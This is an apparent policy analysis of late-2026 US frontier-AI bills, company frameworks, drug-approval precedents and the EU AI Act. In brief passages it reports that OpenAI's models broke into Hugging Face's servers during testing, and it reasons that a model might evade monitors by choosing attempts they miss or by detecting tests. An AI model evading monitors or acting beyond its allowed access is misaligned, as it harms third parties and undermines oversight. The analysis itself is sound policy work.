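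Johnson's argument applies only weakly to a 45-day review, because a company could keep developing its next model while testers examined the finished one. The delay would still matter, since CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind OpenAI's models, and 45 days is about a quarter of that gap. Trump's argument has some support, because in June the government took Anthropic's models off the market in an afternoon, but it relied on a doubtful reading of export law to do so.

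Warner's July bill, the Secure AI Development Act, could allow less time for its compulsory NSA review. Developers would have to give the agency access at least 21 calendar days before putting a model on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That is 15 working days, enough for testers to run automated benchmarks and some simulated attacks, but hardly enough to recruit novices and measure how much the model helps them with laboratory work. Such a study would be hard to complete even in 45 days.

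The July bill (Sen. Warner's office, 2026) defines a frontier model by ability, covering any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The words "could be modified" would bring in a model that refuses dangerous requests if someone could train the refusals away. The definition could also cover a small, efficient model that a computing threshold would miss but, as with Executive Order 14409, developers might not know in advance whether their models were covered. The bill would make testing compulsory but leave the reporting of safety incidents voluntary, which seems the wrong way round, since reporting is a far smaller burden on a company than a three-week delay.

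### The bipartisan Senate draft

Cruz's own negotiations were with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised the terms that Reuters had obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would:

- impose a duty of care, so that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks;
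- let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge that decision in federal court;
- override state AI laws.

Courts usually apply a duty of care after something has gone wrong, by asking whether the company took reasonable precautions. Officials would use the power to block a release earlier, when the evidence is weaker but there is still time to prevent the harm. The duty of care would also apply to a model that the government never tested.

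The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, far fewer dangers than Cantwell's framework covers. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed both a light-touch approach and letting a weak federal standard preempt state laws.

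On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go. On September 15, Thune still called the bill the "right approach" but did not know whether it would get any traction, Roll Call reported. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar both ruled out committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could now consider the bill only in the short session between the election and January.

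The dispute over who runs the tests matters because it determines how effective the power to block a model would be. If companies ran the tests, officials would have to decide whether to block a model using evidence that its developer had chosen. If the government ran them, it would need enough staff to finish before the company lost patience. The change of control in January may also matter, because Cantwell, who was outside the talks, would be in line to chair the Commerce Committee and could decide whether the draft gets a hearing.

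### OpenAI's compulsory review without a veto

"Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", the framework OpenAI published on June 2, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but the developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

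Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the limit because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, so that companies can keep making small improvements without waiting. Compulsory testing would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. The framework sets no date for that, so a government could postpone the requirement indefinitely by keeping CAISI small.

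Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of the framework. She concluded that without a power to refuse, the evaluation would work like "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. She thought this would work for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

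Khan perhaps underrates the disclosure. Suppose CAISI reports that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and the company releases the model anyway a week later. Business customers and insurers would read the report, and after an accident a victim's lawyer would show it to the jury. Few companies would take that risk for a minor product, but a company that feared losing its lead to a rival might. A warning is most likely to need legal backing in that situation.

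A reasonable argument against a veto, which Khan accepts, is that it would put a single government censor between a company and its customers. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which came ten days after OpenAI published the framework, made that worry much more concrete. But a veto need not work the way that letter did. The law could require the government to give reasons and defend them in court, as the Senate draft does.

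Her criticism of the time limit is stronger. If CAISI didn't finish an evaluation in time, the developer could release the model anyway, so the review would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggested a limited extension instead of automatic release. She also questioned OpenAI's plan for private assessors to periodically examine matters such as companies' internal use of models. There are roughly five frontier developers, so the government could do that work itself, probably sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

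### How many testers a deadline requires

This example shows when a time limit makes a review meaningless. Suppose one team takes 30 days to evaluate a model and can complete ten evaluations a year, allowing for leave and time to prepare new tests. Six developers each submit a model every two months, for a total of 36 a year. The table also shows the results if they submit twice as many.

| Teams | Evaluations a year | Unfinished, 36 submissions | Unfinished, 72 submissions |
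|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 52 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| 8 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Under OpenAI's rule, 16 of the 36 models (44%) would go on sale without a completed evaluation if there were two teams. CAISI's recent pace of about 23 evaluations a year is slightly more than two of these teams would manage. Four teams would be enough until submissions grew, after which the share of unfinished evaluations would rise again even if the law stayed the same.

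Estimates based on yearly totals are also accurate only if models arrive at a steady rate, but companies often respond to a rival's launch with their own. If all six submitted a model on the same day, the number of teams needed would depend mostly on the time limit.

| Time limit | Evaluations one team can finish in time | Teams needed for all six models |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0 | No number is enough |
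| 45 days | 1 | 6 |
| 60 days | 2 | 3 |
| 90 days | 3 | 2 |

Under a 21-day limit, even a team with no other work would miss the deadline, unless several teams could share one evaluation. A 45-day limit would give a team enough time to finish one model, but the remaining 15 days would be too short for a second, so the four teams that could handle a normal year would leave two of the six models unfinished. Khan's extension would add 15 days, cutting the number of teams needed from six to three.

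These figures are based on an assumed 30 days per evaluation. Automated tests could shorten that, while studies with human volunteers could easily double it. But any law with a fixed deadline would raise the same problem, and more computers alone wouldn't solve it. Khan pointed out that running evaluations is comparatively cheap. With about $100 million a year, the funding in the June House draft, she expected CAISI's main difficulties to be hiring experts, whom AI companies pay far more, and setting up classified computing.

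Automatic release also gives companies a reason to exploit the deadline. A developer could submit its model during a busy month, or hand over a missing file on day 40. The waiting period should start only when the testers have everything they need, and pause while they wait for an answer from the company. Under the opposite rule, a model could not go on sale until the testers finished, so a government could ban models by refusing to hire testers. A limited extension, followed by a decision that a court can review, avoids both problems.

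Testers can also meet a deadline without doing a proper review. A team with a week left could run a few automated benchmarks, find nothing alarming and publish its report on time. That evaluation would legally count as complete, so the law should specify which tests every review must include.

### Amodei's outline

Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic proposed a stricter one that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies must slow down. Lotz (2026) covered the essay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

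| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | At least one independent evaluator | Government agencies or testers they license, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Can the government block a model? | No | Yes | Yes, including its training and internal use |
| Timing | A deadline, after which the company may release | Risk reports at least every six months | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build later ones |
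| State laws | Override those on the same risks | Override only with an equally strict federal law | A federal minimum; states may go further in most areas |

Anthropic's June plan would include a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let companies choose their own evaluators. The details of Anthropic's plan come partly from The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

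The November outline would require a company to assess a new frontier model's risks each time it began training the model or using it internally, so scrutiny would start much earlier than with a review before release. Evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as an employee and would check that safety controls work as the company describes. They could therefore see whether a manager ignored a warning about the model, which an outsider could not learn from testing a copy of it for 45 days.

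*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* by Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes and assesses these provisions. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure could avoid contested judgments, because risk assessment is so immature. Lifland is probably right, but a procedure can still make officials explain a judgment and let a court check it, which Anthropic did not get in June.

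Amodei's waiting period, the speed limit, covers a different activity from the other deadlines. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human understanding or involvement. A company could apparently sell the model during the wait, as long as nobody used it to improve future frontier models.

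A 75-day wait would delay the next model by less than 75 days, because researchers would keep working with the older model. If the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast, 75 days of work with the old model would equal 50 days with the new one, so they would lose 25 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 37.5 days, and if it made them four times as fast, about 56. The rule therefore slows development only slightly while AI contributes modestly to research, and more as AI takes over the work, which is sensible for a speed limit.

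Lifland modeled how these delays build up over several generations, and estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These median estimates are uncertain and assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland thinks that assumption is generous, and wants a longer wait and an international agreement to slow down.

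As with retesting after updates, the rule should compare each version with the last one that completed the wait, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. Deciding what counts as helping to build a model would be harder. An engineer might use the same assistant to fix a billing system and training software, and only someone with access to the company's logs could tell the two uses apart. The speed limit would therefore depend heavily on the evaluators inside the company.

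Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait on its own models and has also delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would postpone the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect because it would apply to every new model.

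### The charge of regulatory capture

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes an industry that bends regulation to its own advantage, often to keep out competitors. Sacks had argued in September that the companies did not need the government's permission to slow down, Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

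Some people who want more regulation are also suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. Karpf concluded that the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, while Sacks used a similar suspicion to argue against the proposed law.

Amodei had anticipated the accusation in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when critics called this regulatory capture. That reply rests only on the company's sincerity, which outsiders cannot check. The November outline contains a better one. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the outline would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and would not let a company escape liability just by obeying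 the federal law. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

Companies don't simply slow down on their own because one that waits alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. A law would make its rivals wait too. Anthropic's 14-day trial shows that a company can act alone, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone.

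The charge is still partly right where costs are fixed. If audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in the state laws would mostly solve this. By contrast, the speed limit would mainly slow whichever company had the strongest model, and its competitors could catch up in the meantime.

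Khan worried more about a less visible form of capture. Whoever decides how to measure self-improvement also decides, in practice, what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it tests. CAISI can hardly avoid asking them for help, since they employ most of the experts. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers validate them, and giving CAISI the final say over the text.

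## The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act: approval before release and ordered corrections

Three days after Amodei published the November outline, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would forbid developers to release the most advanced AI models without government approval. The same week, three House members put out a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues called the two bills the strongest and most comprehensive on the subject so far.

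### What the two bills propose

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a "major AI safety package", according to Targeted News Service. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and had failed to deal with foreign interference online, and did not want it to repeat that mistake with AI. Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only a law could make every company accept them.

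SAFE stands for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations. The bill's sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on November 19, two weeks before the draft, and Beyer said they were still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

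| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department; CAISI could set requirements for developers |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations (IVOs) | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| When | Before release | Before internal use as well as before release |
| What a model needs | The government's approval | To meet safety standards that the government sets |
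| How the government stops a model | By withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks it |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

Both bills resemble the revised FRONTIER Act, which also has a Commerce Department regulator and a power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards. An earlier bipartisan Senate bill from December 2024, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would also have put a regulator in the Commerce Department, but that Congress ended about two weeks later.

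In their November release, the SAFE sponsors promise civil penalties for violations, "due process" for companies, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The release doesn't specify the size of the penalties or how a company would appeal. These details matter because a fine of $1 million a day, like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would be a minor expense for the largest developers, and a year-long appeal would do little to help a company whose model will be out of date in six months.

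### From application to approval

A licensing system for AI models would take a developer through roughly these steps:

1. The developer applies and describes the version it wants to release, including its safeguards and the tools it can use.
2. It submits evidence that the version is safe enough.
3. Testers check the evidence and run tests of their own. Under the MONITOR Act, IVOs would do this.
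4. The regulator approves the model, refuses it, or approves it on conditions.
5. The developer releases the approved version, and applies again before making a change large enough to need a new approval.

A licensing regulator orders corrections by attaching conditions to its approval. Suppose the testers find that a model can break into company networks, and that its filters stop most attempts but not all. The regulator could approve the model for vetted security firms now and for the public once the developer has improved the filters. The developer has a strong reason to improve them quickly, because it earns nothing from the public until it does. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company could apparently keep selling a model while unfavorable reports accumulated.

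The second step is the hardest, because testing alone cannot prove that a model will never do something terrible. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. A developer that runs an agent through 3,000 realistic tasks without a break-in has shown that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. If customers then give the agent ten million tasks a day, that result is consistent with nearly 10,000 break-ins daily. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million clean runs, all without the model detecting that it was being tested.

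Developers can make a stronger case that a model is safe by combining evidence about the model with evidence about its safeguards. Suppose the model attempts a break-in at most once in 1,000 tasks, and a separate monitor misses at most one attempt in 1,000. Together, they would let through at most one attempt per million tasks, but only if the monitor is no worse at catching this model's attempts than those it was tested on. A model trying to avoid detection would choose the attempts that the monitor misses, so multiplying the two rates could greatly understate the risk. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. A regulator would have to judge the argument as well as the scores, which takes more skill than reading benchmark results.

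A lenient IVO report would also matter more under licensing than under the FRONTIER Act, because it might give the client that paid for it access to a market worth billions. The regulator could still refuse a license, but a small agency that relied on IVOs for its evidence would find it difficult to contradict them.

### Forbidden until approved, or allowed until stopped

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would instead let companies release models without prior approval. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or slow a model that the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to obey.

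When the evidence about a model is clear, the two rules mostly produce the same outcome, though under the second a dangerous model may be on sale for a while first. The outcomes differ when the evidence is unclear or nobody has had time to review it.

| Situation | Forbidden until approved | Allowed until stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows that the model is safe enough | Release after the review | Release at once |
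| The evidence shows that it is dangerous | No release | Release, then withdrawal |
| The evidence is inconclusive | The model stays off the market | The model stays on the market |
| The regulator is late or short of staff | The model stays off the market | The model stays on the market |

Suppose a regulator reviews 40 models a year. It clears 30, finds two too dangerous to release, and can't yet decide on the other eight. Further tests would eventually show that seven of the eight are safe and one is dangerous. If waiting for those tests costs developers and customers $200 million per model, licensing costs $1.4 billion for the seven safe ones. It also prevents any harm the dangerous one would have done in the meantime. If there was a 5% chance that someone would have used that model to cause a disaster before the government stopped it, the expected benefit of licensing exceeds its cost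 only if the disaster would have cost more than $28 billion.

All of these numbers are invented, but the result suggests that licensing makes sense for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because $28 billion is small compared with the damage an epidemic could do. Licensing would be wasteful for models whose worst plausible harm is an expensive data breach.

Open-weight models strengthen the case for approval in advance, because a kill switch cannot reach copies that strangers have downloaded.

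The last row of the table is the most worrying for developers, because a president who disliked AI companies could stop all releases by leaving the regulator without staff. OpenAI wanted the opposite rule in its June framework, with developers free to go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, and the United States has tried both in its drug law.

### Sixty days to stop a drug

In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. No law required the manufacturer to test it for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label was wrong, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. Similarly, in June 2026, officials who wanted a model off the market had to resort to export law.

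Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a deadline it could extend to 180.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had started work there the month before. Kelsey thought the safety data were poor and told the company that its application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted, the 60-day review period began again. This continued for more than a year, until German doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children around the world. The FDA counted 17 of them in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors under the loose rules for experimental drugs.

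The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide is the best-known success of approval before sale. If Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, had been less stubborn or had had twenty other files to read, the drug would have gone on sale by default. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval when the FDA did not respond, and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

The 1962 law also delayed new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after 1962. The law was probably only partly responsible, since some of the decline had begun earlier and other countries saw fewer new drugs too. Regulators get far more criticism for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a good one, because the victims of delay rarely know who they are. But patients with AIDS knew the delays affected them, and by the late 1980s they were protesting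 outside the FDA because promising treatments took years to reach them.

Congress addressed the delay in 1992 by charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to try to meet deadlines for its decisions. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. The FDA now aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application for most new drugs, and within six months for urgent ones. If it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market, but the agency has to explain the delay to Congress and to the companies that fund it.

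That seems a better model for AI than either automatic rule, but it needs steady funding. Companies now pay more than $4 million to apply for approval of a drug that needed clinical trials, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. An AI regulator that charged $4 million for each of 40 applications a year would collect $160 million, sixteen times CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

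Deadlines may also lead regulators to miss safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the agency later withdrew the medicine, added its most serious warning or issued a safety alert. These problems were more common among medicines that it had approved close to its deadline. Reviewers may have hurried, or these may have been difficult cases, which take longest. Congress should worry about the risk of hurried reviews before giving an AI regulator a deadline of 21 or 45 days.

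The 32% is also a reason to keep testing after approval. By the rule of thumb above, a trial with 3,000 patients and no cases of liver failure can rule out a rate above one in 1,000. It would probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Downing and colleagues found that the first serious problem was typically discovered after about four years.

### Incumbents, politicians and foreign rivals

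Critics of licensing often argue that it protects established companies. The application fee is a minor part of the problem, because a developer that has spent $1 billion training a model can afford $4 million, and the FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application. Waiting for approval is harder on newcomers. During a three-month review, OpenAI or Google would still have older models to sell, while a start-up with a single model would have no income. The regulator could help by reviewing first-time applicants sooner, which would take little extra effort because there would be few of them.

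Political pressure is a more serious danger, and the FDA has not always been protected from it. In 2011 the agency's scientists concluded that girls of any age could safely buy an emergency contraceptive called Plan B One-Step without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled them. In 2013 a federal judge found that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and ordered the FDA to lift the age limit. The court corrected her decision, but only after 16 months. A frontier model delayed that long would have lost most of its value by the time its developer won in court.

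An AI regulator would face stronger temptations, because it would control products that produce news, political advice and military software. Critics already suspect that a grudge played a part in the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. A licensing law would give a vindictive official a more reliable way to punish a company than a strained reading of export law. But it would also require the official to apply a standard written in advance and defend the decision to a judge. Much therefore depends on whether the person who signs the approvals can be dismissed at will. Congress has often given regulators fixed terms to protect them, but the Supreme Court has been weakening that protection. In the Commerce Department, the regulator would in any case answer to a member of the president's cabinet.

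The argument about foreign competition depends on how long a review takes. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind OpenAI's models. If American developers had to wait ten months for approval, as drug companies do, American businesses could download a foreign model as good as anything they could legally buy at home. A 45-day review would not have that effect. Licensing also cannot keep out a model that a Chinese company publishes online, because the model does not pass through customs as imported drugs do. The government could still forbid American cloud companies to offer it.

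The comparison with drug approval has other limits. The FDA approves a fixed molecule, while a model changes whenever its developer retrains it or connects it to new tools. Drug companies can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not, but there is no equivalent trial for catastrophes. A bad drug also mostly injures the people who take it, whereas a cyberattack carried out by a model may harm people who never used it.

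The most important difference from drugs is that an AI model can do harm outside the company before it is approved, whereas a dangerous pill in a company's laboratory hurts nobody outside it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers while they were still in testing.

### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE draft deals with this problem directly. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use too.

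The closest American precedent is in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually stations two inspectors at each plant, and they can enter the control room unannounced. It moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't come to think of the plant's staff as colleagues. The record in banking is less encouraging. Evaluators who work on site can still miss things if nobody explains what they are looking at. The main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners working on JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders there lost more than $6 billion on bets that the examiners had failed to understand.

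The evaluators would need roughly the access that a senior researcher has, including to training runs, internal logs and the results of tests that went badly. They could start testing while a model was still in training, so they need not delay its release much. But the government would have to hire them, and twelve evaluators at each of six companies, at $300,000 each including overheads, would cost $21.6 million a year, more than twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. The companies they inspected would also be the most likely to offer them better-paid jobs. Banning evaluators from taking such jobs for a year or two would help, but it would also put off some of the best applicants.

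**Limits on the pace of development.** Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE as the first bill to directly address recursive self-improvement. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop frontier models, such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban AI research that runs without people.

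A limit on capabilities could use the scale that CAISI already publishes, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the limit were a gain of 200 points a year, a developer whose best model solved half of a set of tasks could have one that solved about 76% after one year and about 91% after two. But developers can't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it. A company that exceeded the limit would have a model it could not use, and it would have to guard the weights until the limit rose enough to allow the model's use.

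Limits on computing power avoid this problem because a company knows in advance how much it plans to use. But they would not stop faster progress through better methods, which is where AI researchers might make the largest difference, so CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit. The wording that Hashim and colleagues quote has companies "specify" the bounds as well as obey them. If CAISI accepted any bound a company proposed, the company could choose one it never expected to reach, much as it can choose its own danger threshold under the state laws.

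Under the draft, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party in July, because it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. Victims normally have to show that a company was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is in the company's own logs and experts disagree about what careful development looks like. Basing liability on the model's action would spare victims much of the dispute over carelessness.

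Liability also gives developers a reason to worry about dangers that the evaluators have missed. It is less effective against the worst disasters, because no company could pay for a trillion-dollar one, so regulators need the power to stop a model before it causes such harm.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The complaint is fair, since a developer can release several generations of models in that time. But other systems would not be much quicker. If SAFE had become law on January 1, 2027, its main duties would have started in July 2028, about a year before the first IVO report under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Illinois's audit duty would have started earlier than both, in January 2028.

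The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately, so for more than a year the Secretary could halt a model but would have no federal safety standards by which to judge it. The sponsors could shorten that period by having CAISI publish interim criteria within, say, 90 days, perhaps based on tests it already runs.

### Where companies, campaigners and the White House stand

Advocacy groups had asked for much of this before either bill appeared. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, called for binding government-set standards, compulsory independent evaluation, testing before internal deployment, and no override of stronger state laws. The SAFE draft meets all four requests. Whether the MONITOR Act's testers would count as independent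 depends on who chooses and pays them.

Free-market critics object mainly to letting stronger state laws stand. Londono, writing in October about Cantwell's framework, called a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The argument applies to both new bills. A company could win federal approval under the MONITOR Act and still face a stricter standard in New York.

The companies have not been consistent. OpenAI's June framework would leave every release decision to the developer. In early December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for standards to make sure people "remain in control of the future", but that is compatible with almost any of the bills. Anthropic's position is harder to follow. Its June plan would have let the government block a model. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026),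 in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Six weeks later Amodei again asked for a power to block models and their training.

There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the draft may reflect what Anthropic's lobbyists thought could pass. But lawmakers have reason to read the text a company circulates as well as the essays its chief executive publishes. Others in the industry objected even to the June House draft, and the Washington Examiner reported complaints about its "aggressive auditing regime". A compulsory licence would presumably meet stronger resistance.

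Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Even so, the White House is unlikely to welcome it. Trump's June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, which is what Schiff proposes. In September Trump wrote that the government already had all the power it needed over AI companies, and Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan, which includes a power to block models, as regulatory capture.

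### Prospects for 2027

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act one month before the end of the current Congress, too late for a committee to consider it, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January. The end of this Congress affects the SAFE AI Act's sponsors less because their bill is still a draft.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, which helps both bills get hearings. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, may be sympathetic to approval before release because her framework comes close to it. The three main proposals are similar enough that their sponsors could merge them, perhaps assigning SAFE's government evaluators to the largest companies and IVOs to the rest.

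To pass a law, Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and they are far short of the majorities needed to override a veto. Maloy is the only Republican backing SAFE, which Hashim and colleagues described as the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Still, Republicans are less united on this than Trump's statements suggest. Stan reported that the Senate draft Cruz and Thune negotiated in September also included a power to block unsafe models, although it would have overridden state laws. Moran has been urging fellow Republicans to respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

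A compromise in 2027 is therefore more likely to let the government stop a dangerous model than to require government approval for every release. Republicans would probably demand some preemption in return, which all three current bills rule out. Trump could also decide that a law would be useful because it would give his officials firmer authority than they had in June, but nothing he has said so far suggests he will.

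Even a quick agreement would take a long time to have much effect. If Congress passed the SAFE draft and Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, most of its duties would start on January 1, 2029. Trump's term ends 19 days later, so the president elected in 2028 would appoint the people who enforce it.

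## The European Union's AI Act, with Britain as a contrast

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers who sell the most capable AI models in the EU to evaluate them. The Act, passed in 2024, also covers other subjects, including recruitment software and deepfakes. Nobody could fine developers for ignoring the duty to evaluate until August 2, 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained that power. The Commission exercises it through its AI Office.

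### Which models the Act covers

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is less dangerous than the amount of training computation suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the panel's powers.

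The Commission can change the threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Under S. 2938, the same change would need a vote of Congress.

CSIS concluded that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. They cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

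The EU has since amended the Act, mostly in other areas. A package of changes called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the EU adopted the package, explained that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

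### What developers must do, and what the AI Office can do

A developer of a model with systemic risk has four main duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model against theft. The Act sets no passing score, does not require an outside evaluator, and lets a company release a model without approval.

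The AI Office's powers come in stages, starting with the power to demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model, including its source code, through the usual online interface or by other means. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

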